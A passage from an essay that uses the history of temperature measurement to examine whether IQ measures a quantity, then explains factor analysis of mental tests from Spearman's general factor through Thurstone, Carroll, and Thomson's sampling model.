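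De Luc assumed that cold water and hot water need the same amount of heat to warm by one degree. The English chemist John Dalton thought the mixtures must be hotter than De Luc had calculated, and the French mineralogist René-Just Haüy thought they must be cooler. Each could support his view with a version of the caloric theory, and they could not settle the matter without a thermometer they all trusted.

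The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used the caloric theory to argue for air thermometers instead. In 1821 he derived formulas for the pressure and temperature of a gas:

P = K₁ρ²c² and T = K₂ρc²

where ρ is the density of the gas, c is the amount of free caloric in each molecule, and K₁ and K₂ are constants. Combining them gives P = (K₁/K₂)ρT, so at constant pressure the volume of a gas grows in proportion to its temperature, and a thermometer filled with air is right. The conclusion is very nearly correct, but caloric does not exist. Scientists in this period had several theories of heat, and none of the theories gave them good grounds for trusting one thermometer over another.

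### Regnault asks for less

The French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other, and did not try to prove that any of them gave the true temperature. He built several of each type, varied details that ought not to matter, and compared the readings.

He compared mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. He also compared air thermometers filled to different densities. At about 340°C, two with quite different densities differed by 0.29 degrees, and they differed by less in the comparisons at lower temperatures. From then on, he used only air thermometers above 100°C.

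This test's main assumption is that a real physical property has a single value in a given situation. The test can rule out a type of thermometer but cannot prove that a type which passes is right. Chang points out that several types might have passed while contradicting each other, or none might have passed, and in either case Regnault could not have settled which type was right. When he compared air with another gas, the readings diverged by almost three degrees at the highest temperature. He also used mercury thermometers, which he had just discredited, to measure the temperature of the air in his instrument's connecting tubes, but there was so little of this air that any error hardly affected the result.

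### Epistemic iteration

Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. Scientists start with a standard they cannot justify, use it to learn more, and then use what they learned to correct the standard. They can justify the original standard only later, by the success of the corrections it made possible.

Cavendish designed an experiment to find the freezing point of mercury, but he had to assume that mercury contracts regularly until it freezes. The French physicist Claude Pouillet later combined an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which measures temperature by the voltage between two metals. Each instrument depended on doubtful assumptions of its own, but their readings agreed at around −40°C.

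A sound theory of temperature came last. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, built it on Sadi Carnot's work on heat engines and revised it after James Joule had studied how heat and work convert into each other. In the revised version, the ratio of two bodies' temperatures equals the ratio of the heat an ideal engine takes from the hotter body to the heat it gives up to the colder one. An ideal engine running between boiling water and melting ice would take in about 373 units of heat for every 273 it gave up, so the two temperatures are 373 and 273 degrees above absolute zero. This definition does not depend on the properties of mercury, air or any other substance. Joule and Thomson's later experiments on real gases allowed physicists to work out how far a gas thermometer departs from the ideal scale.

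### From an order to a quantity

Temperature had become a quantity well before Kelvin. Sherry (2011), in *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement*, dates the change to about 1760 and credits the Scottish chemist Joseph Black. Earlier in the century, the German philosopher Christian Wolff had argued that thermometers were only thermoscopes, a view Charles Hutton recorded in his dictionary under *Thermometer*. His objection was reasonable, because nobody could yet show that ten degrees near the bottom of the scale represented the same difference in temperature as ten degrees near the top.

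*After chemistry and electricity, heat* explains that Black realised a thermometer measures the intensity of heat, not its quantity. He found that equal weights of different substances need different amounts of heat to warm by one degree. He used water as the standard for these amounts, which scientists now call specific heats.

If you drop a kilogram of iron at 100°C into a kilogram of water at 20°C, they settle at about 28°C. The iron cools by 72 degrees and the water warms by 8, a ratio of nine to one. If the iron starts at 60°C instead, they settle at about 24°C. The iron cools by 36 degrees and the water warms by 4, again a ratio of nine to one. On a thermometer filled with water, the ratio would have changed between the two experiments. Because it stays nearly constant on a good thermometer, for many pairs of substances, a degree corresponds to a definite amount of heat, and it makes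 sense to call one rise in temperature twice as large as another. Like De Luc's argument, this one assumes that specific heats hardly change with temperature, but many different experiments now jointly support that assumption.

Sherry believes that temperature is a better guide to whether mental attributes are quantities than the models in measurement theory, the mathematical study of how numbers can represent things. If so, showing that IQ is a quantity would take laws in which the size of a difference matters. Suppose ten more points of IQ cut the time children need to learn a list of words by the same fraction anywhere on the scale, and the same held for learning chess openings or French verbs. Ten points would then mean something outside the test. Psychologists know of many things that rise or fall with IQ, but they have no accepted law like this.

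### Eysenck's comparison and the replies

Eysenck argued that people can measure before they have a theory, and that physicists are still in the same position as psychologists. In a 1981 passage reproduced on the web page *Differential Psychology Quote du Jour*, he wrote that physicists have two theories of heat, the thermodynamic and the kinetic, but no unified one. He added that different ways of measuring temperature give different results, and that heat, like intelligence, is in the end defined by the instruments people measure it with. In *Intelligence Testing*, part of his book *Uses and Abuses of Psychology*, he argued that even a person's height is "a construct derived from scientific theory". He wrote that people and metal bars are slightly longer in summer than in winter, and that we need a law about expansion to interpret the measurements.

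Thermometers disagree and temperature is unobservable, but the two theories of heat fit together, and physicists can derive the same temperature from both. Kelvin's definition of temperature does not depend on any instrument, so physicists can calculate a given thermometer's error and correct it. If a child scores 95 on one IQ test and 110 on another, psychologists have no comparable way to calculate which test is wrong. Eysenck also conflated heat and temperature, although Black had distinguished them. Melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer, so a thermometer in the ice does not register the heat.

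Block and Dworkin used the thermoscope to argue that psychologists cannot interpret IQ scores without a theory of intelligence. The instrument's history gives IQ testers more support than that. Its readings changed with air pressure as well as temperature, and scientists dealt with this problem by learning about air pressure, while their ideas about heat were still mostly wrong. Similarly, to find out whether anxiety affects IQ scores, psychologists may need to understand anxiety better than they understand intelligence.

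Atmospheric pressure moves the liquid in a thermoscope without making the room any warmer, so its effect is clearly an error. Schooling is a harder case because it may raise a child's score by making the child more intelligent, or only by teaching the child to answer the test questions. A psychologist needs some view of what intelligence is to decide whether to correct for schooling.

James Flynn, who discovered that IQ scores had been rising from one generation to the next, compared IQ tests to the thermoscope in *Measuring Two Different Things* (Cato Unbound, 2007). Thermoscopes mixed temperature with air pressure, and he argued that IQ tests likewise measure different things in different comparisons. Among people living at the same time, they measure a tendency for some people to do better than average on everything, while between generations they measure changes in particular skills.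 Americans had become much better at classifying things and at solving puzzles made of abstract shapes, but their vocabularies had hardly grown.

Flynn's figures also show that IQ lacks fixed points. He estimated that an average person today would be at the 84th percentile of some past generation on the puzzles and on a subtest called Similarities, equivalent to an IQ of 115. Testers set 100 at the average of a reference group, and that average moves. This is like marking 100 degrees on a thermometer at the average temperature of the year it was made. A fixed set of questions is a more stable reference, but the difficulty of a question such as what a telegram is changes over time.

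### How far the steps match

The first steps match well, as Cronbach and Meehl thought. Testers also ended up with an instrument that ranked people and corrected some of their initial impressions. Regnault's step matches only partly. When testers compare versions of the same test, the results agree fairly well, though not as closely as thermometers that agree to within a fraction of a degree. But different batteries, each fairly consistent with itself, still rank people somewhat differently. This is close to the situation in which Regnault's method could not have decided between types of thermometer.

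Akbay thinks that intelligence testers lack independent ways to measure the same attribute. Pouillet had these for temperature, because his air, alcohol and thermocouple instruments worked on different principles, and temperature is not defined by what happens inside them. Two IQ tests, by contrast, tend to contain similar questions, and testers get much of their idea of intelligence from those questions. Akbay allows that brain research could provide independent evidence, but only if researchers stop judging every brain measure by how well it correlates with IQ. He is right that testers lack independent methods, though Regnault made a lot of progress by comparing air thermometers only with one another.

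Intelligence testing has no equivalent of Kelvin's step, and this limits what psychologists can say about the results they already have. Kellen and colleagues (2021), in *The Problem of Coordination and the Pursuit of Structural Constraints in Psychology*, think that psychology has progressed slowly partly because researchers fail to recognise the coordination problem, the problem of determining how an unobserved quantity relates to what they observe. They use the history of thermometry to argue that empirical means alone cannot solve it.

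Suppose one teaching programme raises children from 5 right answers to 10, and another raises a different group from 10 to 14. The first group gained more right answers, but if the questions get harder quickly after the tenth, the second group may have gained more in reasoning. This is the same problem as deciding whether 25 to 50 on the mercury thermometer is a bigger rise than 50 to 75. If the test is sound, both programmes helped, but a psychologist who says that one helped more is making an assumption about f. Some critics, such as the psychologist Joel Michell, go further and doubt that mental attributes come in amounts at all.

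### Fechner's scale of sensation

Psychologists have gone through a cycle of correction before, with something simpler than intelligence. *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology* (Luchetti, 2024) discusses the German scientist Gustav Fechner, who set out in the nineteenth century to measure the strength of sensations. He had the same problem as De Luc, since nobody had an independent measure of sensation to check his scale against.

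Fechner started from a discovery by Ernst Heinrich Weber. The smallest change in a stimulus that people can notice is a constant fraction of the stimulus:

ΔR / R = c

where R is the stimulus, ΔR is the smallest noticeable change, and c depends on the sense involved. If you can just tell 100 grams from 103, then you need 206 grams to notice a difference from 200. Fechner took each just noticeable difference as one unit of sensation and counted the units. With c at 3 per cent, getting from 100 to 200 grams takes about 23 steps, and so does getting from 200 to 400. Every doubling of the weight therefore adds the same amount of sensation, which gives the formula

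E = z log R

where E is the strength of the sensation and z is a constant.

Fechner assumed that all noticeable differences are equally large as sensations and can be added up like grams. He had no independent evidence for either assumption. He was also the only subject in the weight experiments that supplied his data. Luchetti argues that this made sense because Fechner assumed that all humans share a physiology. The human body was his measuring instrument, and he relied on this assumption instead of standardising the instrument.

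In the 1950s the American psychologist S. S. Stevens tested the first assumption by asking people to judge, for example, when one weight felt half as heavy as another or one sound twice as loud. He found that noticeable differences are not all equal, and he replaced Fechner's logarithm with a power of the stimulus. Psychologists still argue about how the two laws relate. Luchetti still counts the scale as a successful first step, because Fechner's methods gave later researchers something to correct.

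Intelligence testers would have trouble repeating what Fechner did. He could match each sensation to a weight in grams, whereas testers judge how hard a question is mainly by how many people get it wrong. He could also ignore differences between people because he was looking for what they have in common, but an intelligence test is meant to measure those differences. Luchetti adds that intelligence involves several abilities at once, and that the lessons from Fechner do not translate directly into rules for psychologists today.

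### Weight and price

In *Statistics is not measurement*, Uher (2025) argues that IQ testing is not measurement in the physicist's sense. When you buy apples, the shop measures their weight but not their price. The apples press on the scale, and a kilogram means the same thing in every shop, whereas the price also depends on supply, demand and tariffs. Uher regards test scores as "pragmatic quantifications", which can help people predict things and make decisions. The scores have no unit and get their meaning from comparison with other people's scores.

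The comparison suits IQ, which is only a position in an age group. It suits the number of right answers less well, because that number doesn't depend on how other children do. But Uher also requires that a result reflect the property under study and nothing else, and showing this takes theoretical knowledge of both the property and the instrument. De Luc and Regnault lacked that knowledge, so by Uher's standard they were not yet measuring temperature either, although they were making the instruments with which later scientists could measure it.

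Uher doubts that psychologists can simply follow the same route. Voltage, current and resistance always relate in the same way under given conditions, but people develop, change, and understand the same words differently. Weber's constant fraction suggests that some facts about people are regular enough to base a scale on. For intelligence, no one has yet found a regularity as stable as Weber's or Black's.

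## What correlations between tests show: factor analysis

Psychologists have one very stable finding about intelligence, though no law as firm as Black's results on heat. Scores on different mental tests correlate positively, a pattern called the positive manifold. Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods that describe a table of such correlations with a few latent variables, called factors.

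Charles Spearman began factor analysis in 1904 and deliberately put off theory. Psychologists usually decided what they meant by "attention" or "imagination" before looking for its correlations. In *General Intelligence*, Spearman instead started by measuring how closely different abilities go together, and left the nature of whatever connected them as "a later and very different task". He pointed out that physicists had measured electricity precisely without knowing its real nature.

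He held that any correlation too large to be chance shows that two things have something in common. For example, if A's wealth rises and falls with B's, they may own shares in the same company. He accepted that the common element might be a complicated interaction of forces rather than a single thing, but he thought the distinction superficial.

### One general factor

Spearman studied 24 children at a village school. Three people graded the children's intelligence, and he tested how well each child could tell apart tones, shades of light and weights. The nine correlations between a grading and a sense were all positive and averaged .38. He treated each grading and each sense test as a rough measurement, with errors that hide part of the true correlation. The gradings correlated with each other at .55 on average and the senses at .25, and he used these figures to correct for the errors:

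.38 / √(.55 × .25) ≈ 1

He concluded that whatever the gradings had in common was also what the three senses had in common.

To check the formula, he had a man and a woman shoot at a target of numbered bands. The man's rounds correlated with each other at .74, the woman's at .36, and his with hers at .52. The formula gives .52 / √(.74 × .36), or about 1, which is correct because both had aimed at the same series of numbers. So the formula works when the errors are independent, but the result for the children is much less certain, because with only 24 of them, chance can easily shift a correlation of .25 by .2. If the senses really correlated at .45, the formula would give .76.

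Spearman's idea later became a model of test scores:

x = a × g + s

Here x is a person's score on a test, in standard deviations above or below the average, and g is the person's level on the general factor, in the same units. The number a is the test's factor loading, the strength of its relation to g. The rest of the score, s, comes from any special ability the test requires and from luck. The model assumes that the s parts of different tests are uncorrelated with each other and with g.

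To get the correlation between two tests, you multiply each person's two scores and average the products over everybody. The average of g² is 1 because of the units, and every term that contains an s averages out to zero. This leaves

r₁₂ = a₁ × a₂

so the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose vocabulary has a loading of .8, arithmetic .7, block puzzles .6 and digit memory .5. The model then fixes all six correlations:

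| | Arithmetic (.7) | Block puzzles (.6) | Digit memory (.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary (.8) | .56 | .48 | .40 |
| Arithmetic (.7) | | .42 | .35 |
| Block puzzles (.6) | | | .30 |

There are three ways to divide four tests into two pairs. If you multiply the correlations of the two pairs, you get the same number each time:

- r₁₂ × r₃₄ = .56 × .30 = .168
- r₁₃ × r₂₄ = .48 × .35 = .168
- r₁₄ × r₂₃ = .40 × .42 = .168

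They are equal because each is the product of all four loadings, .8 × .7 × .6 × .5. A researcher can run this check on real data without knowing the loadings or what g is.

Real data could easily fail this check. Suppose the arithmetic problems are long and wordy, so that vocabulary and arithmetic both depend on reading, and their correlation is .70 instead of .56. The first product rises to .21 while the other two stay at .168. The loading of vocabulary also now depends on which tests are used to calculate it. It is √(.48 × .40 / .30) = .80 from vocabulary, block puzzles and digit memory, but √(.70 × .48 / .42) = .89 from vocabulary, arithmetic and block puzzles. No single set of loadings fits all the correlations, so some of the tests must have something in common besides g.

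Spearman's most famous correlations come from 23 boys at a preparatory school. For classics, French, English and mathematics, the three products of correlations are .53, .52 and .47. For classics, mathematics, musical ability and telling pitches apart, they are .28, .34 and .28. Within each set, the products are fairly close to equal. Spearman put the chance error in these correlations at only about .01 to .03, but for 23 boys the usual modern formula gives around .1 or more for most of them. So although the data fitted the model, the sample was too small to test it severely.

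He also found an exception in the same school. The element common to two Latin exercises correlated at .86 with the element common to two French ones, so the two elements were not identical and each language had something of its own. He therefore limited his law to activities that are "at all dissimilar". This was reasonable, but it made it easy to dismiss awkward results by saying that the tests were too similar.

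### Several factors

Larger sets of tests mostly failed the check. Thurstone described the reaction in *The Vectors of Mind* (1934), his presidential address to the American Psychological Association. When the products differed, psychologists who believed in g blamed the tests, and those who didn't said there was no g. He thought both were wrong, because a failure shows only that the tests have more than one factor in common, and one of those factors may still be general.

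He was also suspicious of the successes, because a psychologist could pass the check by choosing tests that had just one thing in common or by throwing out the tests that spoiled the result. Several batteries made in this way could each have a general factor, yet a new battery with a few tests from each would need more than one factor. It would then be unclear which factor was g.

Thurstone's example was a set of twenty tests that the psychologist William Brown had used to support Spearman. A colleague had calculated about fifteen thousand differences between products for these tests. Thurstone found that two factors were needed to account for the tests, which fell into a verbal group and a perceptual group. Brown had called the perceptual group g and attributed what remained to verbal ability. Thurstone replied that it would be just as logical to call the verbal group g and attribute the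 rest to a special perceptual ability.

This problem arises whenever there is more than one factor. With two unrelated factors, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on one factor plus the product of their loadings on the other. Here are two sets of loadings for the same four tests:

| Test | General | Verbal versus spatial | Verbal | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | .70 | .30 | .71 | .28 |
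| General knowledge | .70 | .30 | .71 | .28 |
| Block puzzles | .70 | −.30 | .28 | .71 |
| Mazes | .70 | −.30 | .28 | .71 |

In the left-hand pair of columns, all the tests depend on a general factor, and a smaller factor separates people who are better with words from people who are better with shapes. The correlation between vocabulary and general knowledge is .70 × .70 + .30 × .30 = .58, and the correlation between vocabulary and block puzzles is .49 − .09 = .40. The right-hand pair has no general factor, only a verbal and a spatial ability, but it gives the same correlations, so no amount of data on these tests could distinguish between the two descriptions.

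Psychologists call the move from one description to the other "rotation" because it can be pictured as turning a set of axes. Thurstone asked his audience to imagine tests as points on a ball, with closely correlated tests close together. The correlations determine where the points are relative to each other, but not where to draw the axes. Turning the axes changes the loadings but not the correlations.

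Thurstone disliked factors with negative loadings, because it's hard to say what a negative ability would be, and he preferred to look for groups of tests that stay together however the axes turn. In a book the following year, according to Wikipedia's article *The Vectors of Mind*, he recommended placing the axes by a rule he called simple structure, under which each test should load on as few factors as possible and the factors may correlate. In the example, vocabulary and general knowledge would each load .76 on a verbal factor only, block puzzles and mazes would each load .76 on a spatial factor only, and the two factors would correlate at .69. These figures again give correlations of .58 within each pair of tests and .40 between the pairs.

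The rule is a sensible preference for descriptions that are easy to interpret, but the data don't require it. Following it also brought back the general factor. If the verbal and spatial factors correlate at .69, a psychologist can treat them like two tests and explain their correlation with a more general factor, on which each loads .83. In 1938 Thurstone gave people 56 tests and identified seven primary abilities, including memory, number and word fluency. He at first hoped these abilities would be independent but later accepted that they correlate.

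### Carroll's hierarchy

The American psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test scores and in 1993 published a hierarchy with three levels. According to *Giftedness*, a review of theories of high ability, the bottom level contains more than seventy narrow abilities and the middle level contains eight broad ones: fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems), crystallised intelligence (what people have learned, such as the meanings of words), memory and learning, visual perception, auditory perception, retrieval from memory, and two kinds of speed. The general factor is at the top.

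These two terms come from Raymond Cattell, who had worked with Spearman. Cattell's student John Horn extended the list of broad abilities but rejected g, which he regarded as a statistical abstraction that corresponds to nothing in the brain. Horn nevertheless admired Carroll's survey and compared it to Mendeleev's periodic table. The comparison fits in that Mendeleev also arranged his material decades before anyone could explain the arrangement. But Mendeleev left gaps for undiscovered elements and predicted their properties, whereas the list of broad abilities has mostly grown as psychologists thought of new things to test. One version now has 16 entries.

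Most test makers now use a structural model called the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model. *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (McGrew, 2023) traces the name to 1999, when Richard Woodcock, who was developing a test battery, persuaded Horn and Carroll to accept a joint label so that test authors and their publisher could communicate more easily. Both men were soon annoyed that people took the label to mean that they agreed. McGrew, who worked with both, now recommends speaking of CHC theories in the plural. A test that follows "CHC theory" may therefore use a model with or without a general factor.

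Unlike two rotations, which fit the data equally well, the two models can differ in fit. Eight broad factors have 28 correlations between them. In Horn's model these can take any values, but in Carroll's, eight loadings on g have to reproduce all 28. Carroll's model is therefore easier to refute, and in 2003 he concluded from new analyses that it was the better one.

The evidence for the broad abilities is weaker. Woodcock's batteries were the first to follow this framework, and researchers then used data from the same batteries to confirm it, which critics called circular. McGrew concedes the point for the early years but thinks it no longer matters. He cites a joint analysis of six batteries and more than 3,900 people that supported the CHC classification of 65 of 66 tests. But *Exploratory and hierarchical factor analysis of the WJ-IV Cognitive at school age* analyzed a recent edition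 of Woodcock's battery without specifying in advance which tests belonged to which factors. Even when the researchers extracted seven factors, the number in the manual, only processing speed and working memory matched the manual's description, and the general factor was dominant.

### The same factor from different batteries

Thurstone's question of which factor is g would matter much less if different batteries had the same general factor. To find out whether they do, Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004), in *Just one g*, compared three batteries taken by the same 436 adults. The adults were separated twins, their relatives and their spouses from the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart. They took 42 tests over six days. Eleven came from Wechsler's adult battery, 14 from one that Cattell had helped to write, and 17 from one that researchers in Hawaii had used to compare family members.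 Similar tests had different questions or formats. For example, people chose synonyms in one vocabulary test and explained words aloud in another.

The researchers worked out a separate hierarchy for each battery, with three to five narrower factors and one general factor at the top. They then put the three hierarchies into a single model and estimated the correlations between the general factors at .99, .99 and 1.00. A model with just one general factor for all three batteries fitted the scores equally well.

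Correlations this high can be trivial. If you add up many tests that all correlate positively, almost any way of weighting them produces nearly the same total, as the statistician Samuel Wilks showed in 1938. Johnson and colleagues used this theorem to dismiss earlier studies in which several methods of factor analysis gave matching results for the same tests. Their own result is more informative because the batteries contained different tests. Suppose tests within each of two batteries correlate at .40 on average. If tests from different batteries also correlate at .40, the general factors correlate at 1. If they correlate at only .30, the general factors correlate at about .30/.40, or .75. This is essentially the calculation Spearman did for the village school, with far better data.

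Including spouses and relatives in one sample makes the model seem to fit better than it does, but should hardly affect the estimates. A bigger worry, which Lippmann raised about the army tests, is that the test makers drew on a common stock of puzzles. All three batteries contained vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzles with shapes.

*Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the comparison under harder conditions, with 500 Dutch seamen of similar age and a somewhat limited range of ability. The five batteries had many tests of perception and dexterity and few verbal ones. The correlations between their general factors were again at least .95, except those involving the Cattell Culture Fair Test, where the lowest was .77. That test consists of only four sets of abstract pattern puzzles, so its "general" factor probably includes a good deal of skill at this one kind of puzzle. Thurstone had warned about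 this problem, but it appeared only with the narrowest of the five batteries.

Results for children are slightly weaker. Floyd, Reynolds and colleagues (2013), in *Are the General Factors From Different Child and Adolescent Intelligence Tests the Same?*, analysed five samples of 83 to 200 children who had taken at least two of six tests. Three of the correlations between general factors were above .95, and the other two were .89 and .92.

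None of this makes an IQ score a perfect measure of g. Farmer, Floyd and colleagues (2014), in *IQs are very strong but imperfect indicators of psychometric g*, found that the total scores of six tests correlated with g at .88 to .95, with an average of .92. If g also had a standard deviation of 15, people with the same IQ would still differ in g, with a standard deviation of

15 × √(1 − .92²) ≈ 6 points.

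Researchers also cannot calculate a person's exact level of g. Four tests give four scores but involve five unknowns, g and the specific part of each test, so the scores cannot determine them all. The mathematician Edwin Wilson pointed this out in a review of Spearman's 1927 book.

The largest survey of other countries is Warne and Burningham's *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* (2019). They searched for data from countries that were neither Western nor industrialised and found 97 samples with 52,340 people. They analysed each sample separately and found that a single factor was enough in 71 of them. Another 23 had several factors with one general factor above them. On average the first factor accounted for 46 per cent of the differences in test scores, about as much as in Western samples.

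Warne said in a statement from his university, UVU, that they had deliberately looked where intelligence would be least likely to appear if it were peculiar to the West. Their results are strong evidence that mental tests correlate positively almost everywhere, but weaker evidence that the same factor is at work everywhere, because people in different countries took different tests, whereas Johnson gave all her participants the same ones. Any table of clearly positive correlations should also yield a factor on which every test loads, whatever produces the correlations.

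### Whether the testers built it in

A critic can object that the general factor comes from how testers choose their questions. If all the evidence came from scales like Terman's, the general factor would show only that he had followed his own rule for keeping tasks, which is close to the circularity Akbay complains about.

But the factor also appears where nobody was trying to produce it. Spearman found it in school subjects and musical ability, which were not parts of a test, and it appeared in Thurstone's data although he had hoped to find independent abilities. The best case is probably the 1989 edition of Woodcock's battery, which followed the theory of Horn, who did not believe in g. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, an essay in defence of the general factor, reports the correlations between the battery's 29 tests. All 406 were positive, from .046 to .728. When Carroll analysed these tests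 in 2003, he found a large general factor with loadings from .28 to .78. Shortly before his death that year, he and McGrew worked on an analysis of 46 tests from the next edition, taken by 1,618 people aged 14 to 19, which McGrew finished in 2022. The loadings on the general factor ranged from .25 to .86.

The lowest correlation, .046, is between repeating lists of words and recognising incomplete pictures. Two narrow skills can therefore be almost unrelated, and the general factor is clear only when many tests are taken together.

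Testers might also build in the factor when they decide which tasks count as mental tests. Thurstone wrote that however varied a set of stunts is, the correlations between them will be positive if they all take cleverness and not muscle. But a tester who drops every stunt that doesn't correlate with the rest, on the grounds that it doesn't take cleverness, makes this true by definition. Cronbach and Meehl's imaginary investigator did much the same when he set aside reaction time and the sense of touch.

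The objection has some force against the claim that *all* mental abilities correlate, but less against the claim that a very wide range of them do. Selection can remove tests that don't correlate, but it can't create correlations between vocabulary and block puzzles, or between Dutch tests of perception and pattern puzzles. To refute the narrower claim, a critic would need a good number of reliable tests that plainly require thinking and have zero or negative correlations with the usual ones.

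### Missing tests and the name of the factor

Factor analysis cannot detect abilities that nobody tested. If a battery contains no test of judging what other people feel, its factors will look just as tidy. *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities*, a review from an African perspective, lists the 19 countries that Carroll's data came from. Most are in Europe and North America, and South Africa is the only African one. In Zimbabwe and China, traditional ideas of intelligence include wisdom and a social side. The samples that Warne and Burningham collected show that mental tests correlate in such countries, but not that the tests cover what people there value as intelligence. Western researchers have noticed gaps too, and some now propose adding emotional intelligence to the broad abilities.

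A test's loading is fairly stable, but it also depends partly on the other tests in the battery. Johnson and colleagues describe an experiment by the psychologist Robert Thorndike, who put the same 17 tests into each of six batteries of military aptitude tests. The tests' loadings in one battery correlated with their loadings in another at between .52 and .94, with a median of .83.

Factor analysis also doesn't name the factors it finds. Thurstone described a study in which his wife, Thelma, gave eleven attitude scales to about 380 students. People who favoured birth control also tended to favour easy divorce, the theory of evolution and communism, while those at the other end tended to favour the church, prohibition and Sunday observance. Thurstone called the common factor radicalism, but he admitted that it might really be religion, and that he did not know whether it came from temperament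 or religious training. These questions can't be answered from the correlations alone, which would be the same in either case.

To work out what g is, psychologists usually look at the tests with the highest loadings. Repeating digits backwards has a higher loading than repeating them forwards, which suggests that g has to do with manipulating information and not just holding it. Many psychologists think g is close to fluid reasoning, and expect Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of puzzles with abstract patterns, to be one of the best measures of it. But in Johnson's sample, Raven's test had a loading of only .67, although the participants took a modified version. The three vocabulary tests each had a loading of .81 or .82.

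Single tests of knowledge tend to have the highest loadings on g, but when researchers combine tests into broad factors, fluid reasoning often comes out closest to g and is sometimes indistinguishable from it. In *More than "just 1 g"?*, Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026) call this a paradox. One proposed explanation, for which the evidence is thin, is that people use their reasoning to acquire knowledge, so a large vocabulary results from years of good reasoning. Sarraf and colleagues suggest instead that there are two general factors, one of which is merely an index of abilities that support each other. This is speculative, and the pattern it explains doesn't always appear. In McGrew's analysis of the 46 tests, the fluid reasoning factor loaded .83 on g, below the factors for knowledge (.89), reading and writing (.88), and mathematics (.88).

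Psychologists are likely to interpret g as reasoning if they read the first set of results, but may interpret it as what people have learned if they read McGrew's. Deciding between these interpretations would require knowing how people solve the problems, which the correlations don't show.

Carroll, who did more factor analyses than almost anyone, thought that g might reflect something in the brain that makes people process information quickly and efficiently, but he also wrote that the question remained whether it was "merely a mathematical artifact". He found factor analysis most informative when two tests didn't correlate, because the mental processes behind them were then probably different. He was much more cautious about concluding that tests that do correlate involve the same processes. He had good reason to be, because several models produce the same positive correlations without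 any common cause.

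## Different causes that produce the same correlations

Spearman inferred his general factor from the fact that certain products of the correlations were roughly equal, as they would be if a single factor produced them. The inference is safe only if nothing else produces the same pattern. In 1914 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson found another cause that does, although the war delayed publication for two years.

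### Ten tests made of dice

To keep psychology out of the argument, Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, used dice instead of mental tests. If you throw a handful of dice, leave some lying and throw the others again, the two totals correlate, because they have dice in common. Thomson worked out that the correlation is

r = s / √(n₁ × n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of dice in the two totals and s is the number they share. A total of 20 dice and a total of 21 that share 5 correlate at 5 / √(20 × 21) = .24.

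Thomson invented ten "tests", each a set of dice. Of the 145 dice, 109 belonged to one test only. The other 36 each belonged to several tests, but never to more than five of the ten, so there was no general factor. One throw of all the dice gave the ten scores of one imaginary boy. Thomson and his students threw them 36 times, for 36 boys, and put the correlations through the check that Spearman was using then. The check should give a figure of about 1 if there is a general factor. It gave 1.04, and a stricter version gave 1.01.

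A larger class would not easily have exposed the trick. Thomson calculated the correlations his ten tests would have after an unlimited number of throws, and compared them with the correlations between ten tests that all shared 19 dice. The two sets of correlations differed by .016 on average. He estimated that a researcher would need more than a thousand boys to begin to tell them apart, and most of the studies Spearman relied on had tested a few dozen.

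However, Thomson had chosen which tests shared which dice so as to get this result, as he admitted in a note answering Spearman's comments. The experiment showed that a general factor is not the only possible explanation of the pattern, but it did not make the alternative likely. Thomson claimed no more than that, writing that the existence of general ability was, as far as the mathematics went, "an entirely open question".

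### Many small processes

His later version, the sampling model, needs no careful arranging. In this model, the mind contains a large number, N, of small processes, which Thomson called bonds. Some may be inherited and some learned. The strength of each process varies from person to person, independently of the others. Each test uses a random selection of the processes, and a person's score is the sum of the strengths of those selected.

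If one test uses a share p₁ of the processes and another a share p₂, they use p₁N and p₂N of them. Because the selections are random, a share p₂ of the first test's processes will, on average, also be in the second. The tests therefore have p₁p₂N processes in common, and the dice formula gives

r = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

The size of the pool cancels out, so the correlation is √p₁ × √p₂. This is a product of one number for each test, as in Spearman's model, with the square root of the test's share in place of its factor loading.

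In the example of Spearman's model, vocabulary had a loading of .8, arithmetic .7, block puzzles .6 and digit memory .5. The sampling model produces the same correlations if the four tests use shares of .64, .49, .36 and .25. With a pool of 1,000 processes, the tests use 640, 490, 360 and 250 of them, and overlap like this:

| Pair of tests | Processes in common | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and arithmetic | 314 | .56 |
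| Vocabulary and block puzzles | 230 | .48 |
| Vocabulary and digit memory | 160 | .40 |
| Arithmetic and block puzzles | 176 | .42 |
| Arithmetic and digit memory | 123 | .35 |
| Block puzzles and digit memory | 90 | .30 |

These figures are averages, but a particular random selection would typically be close to them. The overlap between vocabulary and arithmetic would typically differ from its average by about eight processes, which changes the correlation by about .01. Only about 28 of the 1,000 processes would be used in all four tests.

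For his essay *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi simulated 1,000 people with 2,766 independent abilities. He gave them 11 made-up tests, the number in a version of Wechsler's battery, each using between 232 and 882 of the abilities. Only three abilities were used in all 11 tests. A single factor still accounted for 48 per cent of the differences in scores, and the data easily passed a standard test of whether one factor is enough. When he repeated the simulation a thousand times with new selections of abilities, the factor accounted for 29 per cent on average.

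Shalizi compared factor analysis to a stopped clock. If your watch has stopped at twelve, it may be twelve, but the watch gives you no reason to think so. He accepted that one ability might lie behind almost all mental performance, and he did not offer his simulation as a picture of how people think. He wrote that its biggest fault was passing the one-factor test too easily, since real test batteries such as Wechsler's fail it. To fit those batteries, the simulation would need some structure, with certain tests sharing more processes than they would by chance.

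### A general factor in pieces

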